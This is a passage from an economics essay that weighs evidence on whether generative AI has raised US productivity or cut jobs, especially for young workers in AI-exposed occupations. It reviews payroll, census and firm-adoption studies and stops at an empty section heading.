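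Productivity growth picked up before companies were using generative AI much. Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, dates the faster growth of about 2.2% a year from mid-2022, several months before ChatGPT's release. Spending on AI was then small relative to the economy, while workers were changing jobs and entrepreneurs were starting businesses at unusually high rates. Syverson concludes that the timing counts against AI as the only initial cause, which leaves open whether it has helped sustain the growth since.

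*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), similarly describes AI's effect on total productivity as small so far and attributes the recent pickup mainly to factors that predate the spread of generative AI. Crane is skeptical about productivity but does see effects elsewhere, having also found the slowdown in coding jobs.

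*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, by Philip Luck, an economist at the Washington think tank CSIS, makes a more detailed case against AI as the cause. Luck argues that many firms kept more workers than they needed through 2020 and 2021 and later let the surplus shrink, which would raise output per hour even without new technology. The industries that had retained the most surplus labor had the sharpest slowdown in hours worked after 2022. None of six measures of AI exposure, including one based on about two million conversations with Claude, predicted which industries slowed.

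This is better evidence than the national totals because it compares industries. But the productivity figures by industry end in 2024, before AI agents were in wide use, so the comparison is of little use for judging 2025 or 2026. Luck also says that hours are now falling, unlike in the early years of the personal computer. But the bureau's figures show that hours were flat in 2024 and rose 0.4% in 2025.

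Luck and other skeptics also cite total factor productivity, which compares output with all the inputs used to produce it, including labor, equipment and software. A version that the San Francisco Fed adjusts for how intensively firms use their workers and machines grew 0.07% in the year to early 2026. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Yicai that by his calculation, growth in the unadjusted measure had turned negative in 2026. He said AI was an excuse for layoffs that resulted from over-hiring.

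Weak total factor productivity is good evidence against an AI boom but poor evidence that AI isn't replacing workers. If a company replaces a worker with software that costs nearly as much, output per worker rises but total factor productivity hardly changes. Luck's best answer is that capital growth has also slowed, which would be odd if firms were buying technology to replace labor on a large scale. He acknowledges that the statistics may be missing investment in intangible assets.

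The supply of workers, which Powell had blamed for much of the slowdown in job growth, also matters. In Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026), published in November, Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics linked stronger productivity to solid output and slow growth in hours, which he traced to the labor force. His firm had earlier treated the lack of acceleration in productivity as evidence against AI replacement, but he now saw stronger productivity and explained it without AI. His explanation may well be right, but it means that productivity growth could not have shown whether AI was replacing workers.

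### Productivity growth without job losses

Even if AI did cause the faster growth, it need not have reduced employment. The growth in hours worked is approximately the growth in output minus the growth in productivity:

$$\text{growth in hours} \approx \text{growth in output} - \text{growth in productivity}$$

According to the March estimates, output grew 2.6% in 2025 and productivity grew 2.2%, so hours worked grew 0.4%. If AI adds one percentage point to productivity growth, and customers buy enough more to add one point to output growth, hours grow as fast as before.

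The productivity figures are also almost the same whether or not displaced workers find new jobs. In the example of 100 workers, if the displaced worker stays unemployed, total employment falls by one and output per worker rises 1.01%. If that person finds another job and produces one unit there, 100 workers produce 101 units, so total employment is unchanged and output per worker rises 1%.

### Adoption costs and the J-curve

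Slow productivity growth does not rule out that AI is replacing workers, because companies often spend heavily on a new technology before it pays off. In what Brynjolfsson calls a J-curve, measured productivity dips while firms retrain staff and reorganize work, then rises. He thinks the US economy is now moving from this investment phase to a "harvest phase."

Suppose software takes over the work of three people at a company that makes 100 units with 100 employees. If the company assigns those three to redesigning its processes, it still makes 100 units with 100 people, so its productivity does not change. If it also hires three specialists, productivity falls by about 3%. Once the redesign is finished and the company needs only 97 people, productivity is about 3% above where it started. The new processes are a valuable investment, but the statistics may not include them in output.

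Furman told Yicai that some firms were at the first stage and had hired many people to work out how to use AI. He said most firms had not yet adopted it on any scale, and perhaps 10% had already made large gains. Productivity losses at first-stage firms could offset much of the gain at that 10%, even if both groups were using AI to do work that people used to do. This weakens Oxford Economics' inference about replacement more than it weakens the case that total employment has held up, because first-stage firms have not yet cut staff overall.

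Computers followed roughly this path. Productivity growth was slow through much of the 1970s and 1980s and then picked up from 1995 to 2005, as Fortune (2026) noted in February. But the J-curve fits almost any national figure, since its supporters can attribute slow growth to investment and fast growth to the returns on that investment. Slok said AI might or might not follow such a curve.

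## Payroll records and the decline in jobs for young workers

National productivity and employment figures cover all workers, so a sharp change for one small group may not show up in them. In February, the main evidence cited against "no effect" concerned workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment in this group had fallen well behind that of other young workers, while older workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap. The three Stanford researchers first published the study in August 2025 and have revised it twice, changing its headline figure each time.

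### What the payroll records contain

ADP handles payroll for US firms that together employ more than 26 million people. The researchers use only firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which leaves 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. Because the set of firms stays the same, a company with 5,000 employees that switches to ADP is not counted as 5,000 new jobs. But the sample also leaves out firms that opened or closed during the period.

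The great advantage of payroll records over household surveys is sample size. The previous version of the study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), had 250,000 to 350,000 workers aged 22 to 25 in its main sample each month. The CPS reached about 44,000 to 51,000 employed people of all ages.

About 30% of the records have no job title, and the latest version fills in the same person's title from another month where it can. ADP's clients tend to be larger than the average employer and to have more workers in exposed occupations. The raw records are confidential, so outsiders cannot check them. ADP also helps fund the Stanford lab, though the lab publishes updated results for each occupation every month.

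The researchers sort occupations into five groups by AI exposure, mainly using the same scores from OpenAI's research that the Yale team used. They then compare the groups' employment growth since November 2022 within each of six age bands. The age comparison rules out some simple explanations. If companies needed fewer customer service staff for reasons unrelated to AI, older staff would presumably lose jobs too, but employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10% in the two most exposed groups.

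Individual occupations show the same contrast. By September 2025, the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 in the ADP data was nearly 20% below its late-2022 peak, while the number of older developers had grown. AI can do little of the work of nursing and home health aides, and in those jobs employment grew faster for young workers than for older ones.

### How the headline figure went from 13% to 19%

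The study's three headline figures look like a steady deterioration, but they do not form a series, because the researchers changed the measure:

| Version | Data through | Headline figure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | 13% | Most and least exposed fifths, adjusted for changes at each firm |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | 16% | Same |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | 19% | Two most exposed fifths and the other three, unadjusted |

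The gap was already 15% in July 2025 by the simpler measure used in 2026, so it widened by 4 percentage points in eleven months, not 6.

The 19% is a relative employment gap, meaning how far a group's employment has fallen below the level it would have reached by growing as fast as a comparison group's. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the more exposed jobs and rose about 10% in the less exposed ones:

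$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 1 - 0.81 = 0.19$$

For every 100 young workers in exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end. There would have been 110 if their employment had kept pace with the comparison group's. The gap of 21 is 19% of 110. Of those 21 jobs, 11 are an actual decline and 10 are growth that did not happen. How confident we can be that this growth would have happened without AI depends on how good the comparison is.

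The measure can also count one person twice. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a warehouse job lowers employment in the exposed group and raises it in the comparison group, even though the graduate is employed either way. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only 1.9%.

The earlier headline figures came from a stricter test, which compared workers at the same firm in the same month. If a bank cut a tenth of its staff at every level of AI exposure, this test would show no effect. The researchers say they now emphasize the simpler comparison because it requires no modeling choices. That is a fair reason, but the stricter test's results have also weakened.

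In an appendix, the researchers repeat the August 2025 test after improving how they match job titles to exposure scores. The estimated decline for the most exposed fifth is about 5%, compared with 11% in the original release, and is no longer statistically significant. The decline for the next most exposed fifth is about 12% and is still significant. With looser rules about which firms to include, the declines are about 7% and 11% respectively, and both are significant. An effect of AI should, if anything, be larger in the most exposed jobs, so this ordering counts somewhat against the AI explanation. Exposure scores are too rough, though, for it to be strong evidence.

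These percentages are converted from log points, the unit the researchers used. Based on the same conversion, the published figures appear slightly too high. The November version reports a decline of 15 log points, which is a fall of about 14%, not the published 16%.

Without the adjustment for firms, young workers' employment grew about 19 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed fifth, and this gap has kept growing. Changes that affected whole firms, such as a downturn in their industry, could account for more than half of the gap, because it is much smaller among people working for the same employer.

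### Why a large gap barely changes the total

Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in November 2022. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%. If the young workers' share was a full 10%, the total breaks down like this:

| Group | Share of workers, November 2022 | Change by June 2026 | Contribution to total growth |
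|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 22–25, more exposed jobs | 5.7% | −11% | −0.6 points |
| Ages 22–25, less exposed jobs | 4.3% | +10% | +0.4 points |
| Ages 26 and over | 90% | +6.9% | +6.2 points |
| All workers | 100% | +6% | +6.0 points |

The growth rate for older workers is calculated to make total growth equal 6%. The decline among young workers in exposed jobs reduced total growth by at most 0.6 percentage points over more than three and a half years. If their employment had instead grown by 10%, with the same growth for everyone else, the total would have grown by about 7.2%.

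A loss of 0.6% of the roughly 158 million payroll jobs in the US would be about a million jobs, or 23,000 a month, far too few for the government's employer survey to detect. A million is a generous upper limit, because ADP's clients employ a disproportionate share of workers in exposed occupations and the gap in national surveys is much smaller.

Even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, employment across all ages grew by about 4%. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) therefore lists the lack of economy-wide displacement first among its six findings. The Stanford and Yale studies agree on total employment, although press coverage in February often presented them as opposing answers to one question.

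Richardson reported in *Canaries Dashboard*, a monthly update from ADP's research arm, that employment in AI-exposed occupations fell in June 2026. One month is too short to establish a trend, but a continued fall across all ages would be more serious than a decline limited to young workers.

### Fewer hires, not more departures

Brynjolfsson and colleagues examined whether employment fell because more people left or because fewer were hired. They counted a hire when someone appeared at a firm where they had not worked the month before, and a separation when someone disappeared from a firm. Since 2022, both rates have fallen at every age, consistent with a low-hire, low-fire market. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in highly exposed jobs as in jobs with little exposure. Hiring fell further in exposed jobs, which accounts for the difference in employment.

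If employers had been dismissing young workers because software could do their jobs, separations should have risen instead. The pattern fits employers who hire fewer graduates than before and let the junior workforce shrink as people leave or grow older. The Challenger count would miss almost all of this decline. There may be exceptions, since the researchers cite a study of California unemployment claims that found suggestive signs of higher layoff rates among exposed workers with college degrees.

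A general hiring freeze can look like a problem that affects only the young, because a narrow band of the youngest workers depends more on hiring than other age groups do. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65. If employers hire and dismiss nobody for a year, the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter. The older groups keep their size because younger colleagues age into them.

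The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) makes a similar case without the arithmetic. Young adults usually find work through newly created vacancies, so they are often the first to suffer when hiring slows. Their employment rate has fallen relative to prime-age workers' since April 2023. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Slok, Apollo's chief economist, also continued to blame slow hiring for young people's difficulties.

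A general freeze does not by itself explain why young people did worse in exposed jobs than in other jobs. Exposed jobs do depend somewhat more on hiring people in their early twenties, because many require a degree and graduates start work later, and this could explain part of the gap. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, where this difference matters less. The rate at which people aged out of the youngest band also changed little. The freeze probably magnified the decline, but something else must explain why hiring fell most in exposed work.

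### Automated tasks and the value of experience

The researchers' most direct evidence that AI contributed to the decline comes from Anthropic's data on whether people hand tasks over to Claude or work on them with its help. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly handed tasks over, but not in those where they mostly used Claude as an aid.

When the researchers considered both kinds of use and total use together, only handing tasks over to AI was clearly associated with young workers' employment. When this kind of use was one standard deviation higher, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower at ages 22 to 25, about 4 points lower at ages 26 to 30, and almost the same past 40. Neither higher interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce this pattern.

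A possible explanation is that language models are good at what people learn from textbooks and written procedures, which is most of what a new graduate can offer an employer. Experienced workers also know things that nobody has written down. To test this, the researchers had an AI model rate more than 7,500 job titles for how much they rely on each kind of knowledge. Employment of young workers did grow more slowly in occupations that rely on textbook knowledge, but the link was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for the share of college graduates in each occupation.

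They also found that young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19% in the states with the most Claude use per worker, and by less elsewhere. This is consistent with an effect of AI, but states with heavy use may also have more of the technology companies that over-hired.

Base pay has hardly diverged between more and less exposed jobs. A fall in demand for young workers should eventually hold down their pay, so the lack of divergence is slight evidence against any explanation based on demand, including AI. But employers are slow to adjust salaries, and the ADP measure leaves out bonuses and stock, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs.

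### Interest rates and the start of the decline

The best-known objection in early 2026 was that much of the decline happened too soon for companies to have redesigned junior jobs around AI. Iscenko and Curto Millet, both economists at Google, pointed out that almost half of the decline in the two occupations the study highlighted, software engineering and customer service, had occurred by June 2023, about seven months after ChatGPT became available. OpenAI did not release its version for large companies until August 2023, and late that year fewer than 10% of large businesses planned to use AI within six months.

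The Google economists proposed interest rates as the cause of the decline. Job postings in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began to raise rates. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) reports that rates had risen by more than 5 percentage points by the summer of 2023. About 38% of workers in the most exposed occupations, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed, are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, which the economists consider especially sensitive to the cost of capital.

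Google sells AI to employers, so this conclusion suits the company. But the posting data came from Lightcast, and *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) reports that New York Fed researchers also found that the relative decline in postings began before ChatGPT.

The Stanford team replied on February 9, during the dispute over AI-washing, with *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The paper used earlier estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to interest rates. Occupations exposed to AI were less sensitive to rates on average, since the most sensitive include construction jobs, which have little exposure to AI. In the August 2026 version, accounting for this sensitivity changes the shortfall among young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations only from 17.9 to 17.8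 percentage points.

The reply shows that exposed jobs are not simply the jobs that usually suffer when interest rates rise, but it doesn't rule out an unusual effect on technology and finance in 2022. Its estimates come from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflect effects on goods-producing industries. The researchers acknowledge that the estimates may not capture what the 2022 increases did to office work. The estimates also do not vary by age.

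When the Stanford team adjusted for changes at each firm, the decline became significant only in 2024, and they wrote that other factors probably explain at least part of the earlier fall. This makes the AI explanation more plausible for the later period, when companies had better tools and more time to use them, but not all of the decline since November 2022 should count as a possible effect of AI.

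The researchers have also changed their account of the years before ChatGPT. In November 2025 they wrote that exposure had not meaningfully predicted young workers' employment in earlier periods, including the pandemic. In August 2026 they reported that exposed jobs had gained about 13 percentage points relative to other jobs by mid-2020 and had since lost about 30. Roughly 13 points of that loss reversed the pandemic gain, returning exposed jobs to about their 2018–2019 position by November 2022, and the remaining 17 took them well below it.

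The gap was still widening in 2026, long after interest rates had peaked and begun to fall. This is a strong argument that the end of the pandemic boom isn't the whole explanation, because if it were, the gap should have stopped widening in late 2022. Part of the recent widening could still be a delayed result of the 2022 slowdown, however. A lasting drop in hiring that year would keep reducing the number of workers aged 22–25 for up to four years, as the larger groups hired earlier turned 26, though most of the adjustment would happen faster because young people change jobs often.

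Frank and colleagues first reported similar doubts in January 2026 and revised their paper in October. Three of the five researchers are affiliated with the lab that Brynjolfsson directs. Frank and colleagues used state unemployment insurance claims to estimate the risk of unemployment in each broad occupational group. The risk in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022 and leveled off after ChatGPT's release. When they allowed exposed occupations to respond differently to the Fed's interest rate, the period after ChatGPT's release no longer made a significant difference to this risk.

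This test has limited bearing on the Stanford result because people who have never held a job usually cannot claim unemployment insurance. Most of the claims come from experienced workers, and the Stanford researchers found no comparable gap among them either. The test also relies on one national interest rate, which rose through 2022 and much of 2023, so anything else that changed over the same months could produce a similar result.

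Their second analysis, which is more relevant, uses more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. The graduating classes of 2021 and 2022 were less likely than earlier classes to start in highly exposed jobs, and the shortfall began months before ChatGPT was released. Those classes were also underrepresented in well-paid jobs generally, which suggests a weak market for graduates more than a problem specific to AI. Neither shortfall changed sharply when ChatGPT came out. But the job histories end in December 2024, so they cannot show what caused the further widening in the ADP data since then.

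### Remote work

The occupations that AI could change most are largely the ones people can do from home. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) report a rank correlation of 0.77 between AI exposure and suitability for remote work. Software developers and management consultants are near the top of both rankings, and electricians and janitors are near the bottom. Researchers who consider only AI exposure could therefore mistake an effect of remote work for an effect of AI.

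Remote work could reduce junior hiring because new employees need supervision and learn by watching colleagues. Both are harder at a distance, so a company may prefer someone who already knows the job. Lambert and Schindler tested this idea with 243 million new hires, taken from online résumés, and 407 million job postings in the US, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025.

When analyzed separately, AI exposure and remote work each predicted a decline in junior workers' share of new hires. An increase of two standard deviations in either predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points by 2025. When the two were analyzed together, the association with remote work remained, but the association with AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. In another test, firms that had advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 hired relatively fewer juniors over the next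 three years than other firms with a similar mix of occupations.

Lambert and Schindler do not rule out that AI has affected jobs. Their results cover only the balance between junior and senior hiring, and they end in 2025. The postings also complicate the interest-rate argument. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that ads for junior and senior roles in exposed occupations fell in parallel, but Lambert and Schindler found that the share of ads open to people with little experience fell more in exposed occupations than in others. The two teams define junior roles differently, which may explain the disagreement.

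Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's method to the ADP records and got nearly the opposite result. With both factors included, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI exposure predicted a fall of 1.5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025, while remote work predicted a slight rise. They attribute the difference to the data. They also had to define junior workers by age, whereas Lambert and Schindler used the seniority of the role, so a 40-year-old starting a new career could count as junior in Lambert and Schindler's study but not in theirs.

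AI exposure and suitability for remote work overlap so much that small differences in the sample can determine which one appears to explain the decline, so neither result settles the matter. Exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as those of bank tellers and receptionists, offer a cleaner test. In the ADP data, young workers' employment grew more slowly in these jobs too. Remote work cannot explain that directly, though it may well explain part of the decline among consultants and programmers.

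The two causes may also have worked together. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming argues that remote work made the later use of AI easier. It weakened the informal training that had made juniors worth hiring, and it moved office work into tickets, shared documents and message threads that software can read. Deming cites research showing that firms that adopted remote work during the pandemic were later more likely to invest in AI. If he is right, an analysis that removes the effect of remote work would also remove some of the effect of AI.

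### Education

Only the adjustment for education greatly reduces the Stanford result. When the researchers account for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the shortfall in the most exposed fifth falls from 18 to 9 percentage points and is only weakly significant. In the sample of firms that begins in 2021, it falls from 19 to 6 points and is no longer significant.

The smaller figure is closer to the truth if the job market for recent graduates weakened for reasons other than AI. For example, employers may have found them less well prepared because the pandemic disrupted schools and universities. But if AI mainly replaces the kind of knowledge that people acquire at college, education is part of how AI affects hiring, and adjusting for it removes some of the effect the researchers want to measure. They treat the two figures as the ends of a range. The data cannot narrow the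 range much because the exposure groups barely overlap in education. In the least exposed fifth, no occupation has a workforce with more than 35% college graduates.

In occupations with few graduates, young workers' employment still fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed ones, and a similar difference appeared among workers up to age 30. Graduates' poor preparation therefore cannot explain the difference. Frank and colleagues also report that, after ChatGPT's release, graduates whose courses covered more of the tasks AI can do found work slightly faster than other graduates, which would be surprising if AI had made their training worthless.

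The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* reports that employment rates of young adults have lagged behind those of other workers at every level of education. This weakens the case that a problem specific to college graduates explains young people's difficulties. It also weakens explanations based on AI alone, because people without degrees are less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI.

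### The gap in national data

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their results with the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey of households. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew 2.2 percentage points less than in the least exposed fifth, though the margin of error included zero. In the ADP sample, the gap over a comparable period was six times as large, at 13.2 points.

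In professional services, information and finance, the gap between exposed and other jobs is similar in the two sources, at 21 points in the survey and 23 in the ADP data. These industries employ about a third of the young workers in the ADP sample but only about a fifth of those in the survey. The sources differ most in education, health care and public administration, where exposed jobs did much better than others in the survey and slightly worse in the ADP data. Part of the difference may come from changes the Census Bureau made to its population weights. Without weights, the survey's national gap is 4.7 points, still much smaller than ADP's.

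This matters more for total employment than any of the rival explanations, because young people whom ADP's clients did not hire may have found similar work at hospitals, schools or small new firms outside the sample. The researchers raise this possibility and warn against applying the size of their estimates to the whole economy. However, the survey comparison ends in 2024, and the gap between the most and least exposed fifths in the ADP data had reached about 20 points by mid-2026.

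More recent national data show no jump in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026 compared with earlier summers. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined CPS data for June, July and August because they thought this might be the first year in which enough workplaces used AI for an effect to appear. Recent graduates' unemployment also did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or of young people without degrees. Counting those who wanted a job but had stopped looking did not change the conclusion.

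Unemployment among new graduates was nonetheless high, at 5.6% in early 2026 according to SIEPR, up 1.6 percentage points in three years. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence of a link with remote work. Their samples are far smaller than ADP's, so they could have missed a moderate effect of AI.

The best independent support for the Stanford result comes from government employment records. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses data that link workers to employers to follow hiring of people aged 22 to 24 by industry and state. In the most exposed fifth of these industry-state combinations, early-career employment fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, after statistical adjustment, while it remained stable in less exposed industries. A drop in hiring caused most of the decline, and the pattern appeared across most sectors. The hiring rate had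 largely recovered by early 2025, but only because there were fewer young employees to measure it against.

These records do not depend on who uses ADP, so the unusual mix of ADP's clients cannot explain the whole pattern. But they do not identify occupations, and an industry with high average exposure to AI also employs people whose work AI hardly affects. Tucker estimates that changes in monetary policy could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline through mid-2025, more than the Stanford team's comparison implied. Some of the trends had also begun to shift around the start of the pandemic, and Tucker names remote work and rising education levels as possible reasons.

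Tucker finds that hiring dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release. This timing closely links the decline to AI, but it also faces Iscenko and Curto Millet's objection, because almost no company had a working system in the first months of 2023. Employers could have limited junior hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon. Tucker's data cannot distinguish that from a reaction to the rapid rise in interest rates over the same months. The estimate for monetary policy covers only the part of the decline that past responses to rates would predict.

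## Comparing firms that adopted AI with firms that did not

The payroll and Census Bureau records show that young people fared worse in work that AI could do, but not whether their employers were using AI. An occupation gets the same exposure score at an insurer that drafts its claims letters with a chatbot as at one that has never bought AI software. Several teams have therefore compared firms that adopted AI with firms that did not. None of the four studies described here found that total employment fell at adopters, though one found that adopters employed fewer junior staff relative to other firms.

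### How the comparison works

Researchers measure how employment changed at adopters and subtract the change at similar firms over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences:

$$\text{estimated effect} = \text{change at adopters} - \text{change at other firms}$$

If employment grew by 3% at firms that adopted AI and by 5% at firms that did not, the estimated effect of AI is −2 percentage points. The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a bad year for hiring programmers. Comparing occupations by their AI exposure scores removes fewer outside influences because, as Brookings points out, exposed occupations may also differ from others in pandemic over-hiring, suitability for remote work or reliance on immigrant workers. Two firms that employ the same kinds of people differ much less in these ways.

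The method assumes that, without AI, the two groups would have kept growing or shrinking in parallel. Researchers can check whether they did so before adoption, but not whether they would have continued without AI. The main danger is that growing firms adopt AI first. A startup that has just raised $20 million may buy AI subscriptions and hire 30 people in the same month, and researchers using this method would attribute the hiring to AI.

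Even an accurate estimate of AI's effect on employment at adopters can be wrong for the whole economy. Suppose an adopter grows from 100 employees to 110 by taking customers from a rival, which shrinks from 100 to 90. The comparison shows a 20-percentage-point advantage for the adopter, but total employment hasn't changed. Or suppose every employer, adopter or not, cuts hiring by 5% because it expects AI to take over junior work. The comparison shows no effect, although employment has fallen. Economists call this the "missing intercept" problem.

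### Fewer junior staff at firms that advertised AI roles

In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) used LinkedIn résumés and job ads compiled by Revelio Labs, a workforce data company. Their May 2026 revision covers about 281,000 US firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for a "GenAI integrator," someone to bring generative AI into its work. To find these ads, they searched almost 200 million postings for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "prompt engineering," then had a language model sort the 603,000 matches. About 132,000 ads from 10,433 firms qualified. These adopters made up 3.7% of the firms but had 16% of the jobs.

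Junior employment at adopters and other firms moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022. It began to fall at adopters in the first quarter of 2023, and six quarters later it was about 9% lower relative to other firms. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015 and continued to do so. The junior decline was concentrated in jobs highly exposed to AI. In a sample of 1,000 firms, tasks that AI can do also became rarer in adopters' ads for junior jobs but not for senior ones. That result was only marginally significant in some versions of the test, but it is useful because it concerns the tasks that make up the jobs.

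As with the ADP payroll gap for young workers, the decline came from hiring. Adopters' junior hiring fell by about four per quarter relative to other firms, while their junior departures fell by about one. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe this as an 80% drop in hiring, but they appear to have divided by the average for all firms, about five junior hires per quarter. Adopters are much larger and averaged 30 hires per quarter, roughly half of them junior, so their junior hiring probably fell by 25% to 30%.

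The timing of the decline is a problem for the AI explanation. Before 2023, only about 30 firms a month advertised their first integrator role, so about 500 of the 10,433 adopters had done so when the decline began. Because the main comparison treats all 10,433 as adopters throughout, much of the early decline probably happened at firms that had not yet adopted AI by the study's own measure. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over. But technology companies had over-hired during the pandemic, which could also explain part of the decline, since nearly a quarter of adopters were in the information sector, compared with 6% of other firms.

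Hosseini and Lichtinger also tracked each firm from the date of its first integrator ad. Junior employment was steady for two years before the ad, began to fall about two quarters after it and was 8% lower after two years. This is better evidence because it links the decline to adoption and not just to early 2023. But it is hard to reconcile with the main comparison. If firms that adopted in 2024 had been losing junior staff since early 2023, this test should show a decline before adoption, but junior employment was steady.

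The researchers found no sign that adopters had been unusually sensitive to interest rates between 2015 and 2021, but rates never rose as fast in those years as in 2022 and 2023. The decline also remained after they controlled for broad industry trends. Neither check accounts for remote work, which Lambert and Schindler found was a better predictor of the shift away from junior hiring.

Even if AI caused the whole decline, the effect on total employment would be small. Adopters have 16% of the jobs in the sample, and about 41% of their staff are junior, so a 9% decline in junior employment amounts to roughly 0.6% of all jobs in the sample. Growth in senior roles or hiring at other firms could offset some or all of that.

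### No drop in total job postings

In a March note, *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, Federal Reserve Board economists Liu and Webber (2026) looked at total job postings from September 2023 to November 2025. For 72 industries, they measured adoption by the share of businesses that told the Census Bureau they used AI. For more than a million individual firms, they used the share of earlier job ads that asked for experience with AI or machine learning.

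Neither measure predicted a significant fall in postings over the following year. Taken at face value, the estimates for individual firms imply that AI raised postings in 2025 by between 0.04% and 0.13%. Liu and Webber treat the effect as zero and do not claim that AI caused the increase, which more plausibly reflects the kind of firm that invests in AI. The industry estimates are much less precise. With about 10% of businesses using AI, the estimate for postings six months later is compatible with anything from a 4% fall to a 3% rise.

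Hosseini and Lichtinger, by contrast, found that adopters' job postings fell relative to other firms' starting in early 2023. The dates may explain much of the disagreement, because Liu and Webber's data start in September 2023. A firm that cut its postings early that year and then held them steady would show no change in their data. Total postings can also hide a change in the kinds of workers firms want. If a bank replaces ten ads for junior analysts with ten for senior ones, its total stays the same. Liu and Webber acknowledge that some workers could be having a harder time because of AI.

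### Growth at the firms that spent most on AI

Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, published on June 30, identified adopters by how much firms paid AI vendors. The payment data came from Ramp, which handles corporate cards and bill payments. The researchers linked these payments to Revelio's headcounts for 21,559 US firms through February 2026. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. Because adopters were already growing faster than firms that never adopted, they compared adopters with firms that adopted later.

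The study's best-known finding, a 10% rise in employment in the two years after adoption, applies only to the roughly one-third of adopters that spent the most per employee, an average of $34 a month at the start. The other adopters averaged $3 and had no significant change in employment. SIEPR attributes the growth to the highest spenders in one passage but reports the 10% for adopters in general in another.

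The 10% is also an average over the 24 months, not the gain at the end. High spenders' employment was 2% above the comparison group's after three months, about 21% above after a year and 32% above after 18 months. Their entry-level employment was 12% higher on average, the opposite of what Hosseini and Lichtinger found.

It is hard to believe that AI alone produced effects this large. The average high spender had 27 employees and so paid about $900 a month for AI, which is unlikely to have made the firm a third larger within 18 months. More likely, many of these firms had new funding or new customers and spent the money on both software and staff. Venture capital backed 34% of adopters but fewer than 10% of the firms that never adopted. Using later adopters for comparison helps correct for such differences, but not if firms tend to start buying AI just as they start to expand. In three of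 the eleven earlier months the researchers checked, high spenders already differed significantly from the comparison group. The gains were statistically significant only in the information sector.

The high spenders were also so small that their growth hardly affects the total:

| | High spenders | Other adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 1,664 | 3,969 |
| Average employees before adoption | 27 | 193 |
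| Total employees | 44,000 | 768,000 |
| Estimated effect on employment | +10.2% | −0.6% |
| Implied change in jobs | +4,500 | −4,600 |

The last row is a rough calculation, since an average across firms may not hold for larger ones. The −0.6% is statistically indistinguishable from zero, with a margin of error that runs from a loss of about 28,000 jobs to a gain of about 20,000. The growth at high spenders therefore does not reliably show how adoption affected total employment, even among Ramp's customers.

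Two of the three researchers work for Ramp, and the third, Lisa Simon, is Revelio's chief economist. Ramp sells services for managing business spending and publishes an index of AI adoption. Revelio sells workforce data to investors, companies and governments, according to Revelio Labs' *Lisa Simon on How AI Is Changing Work*. The researchers' data are unusually direct, but their conclusions go further than the results. They advise young people choosing between similar employers to pick the one that uses AI, and tell readers to be skeptical of chief executives who blame AI for layoffs. The skepticism may be justified, but growth at firms with 27 employees can't show why a large company laid people off.

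Headcounts also leave out freelancers, so none of the employment figures here would capture a shift from freelance work to AI. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, had already used Ramp's records to study this shift, and found that firms that had relied heavily on online freelancers took up AI more intensively and spent less on freelance work. According to the summary by Kharazian and colleagues, firms spent about three cents more on AI for each dollar less they spent on freelancers. That fits Duolingo's use of AI in place of contractors.

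### The Danish comparison

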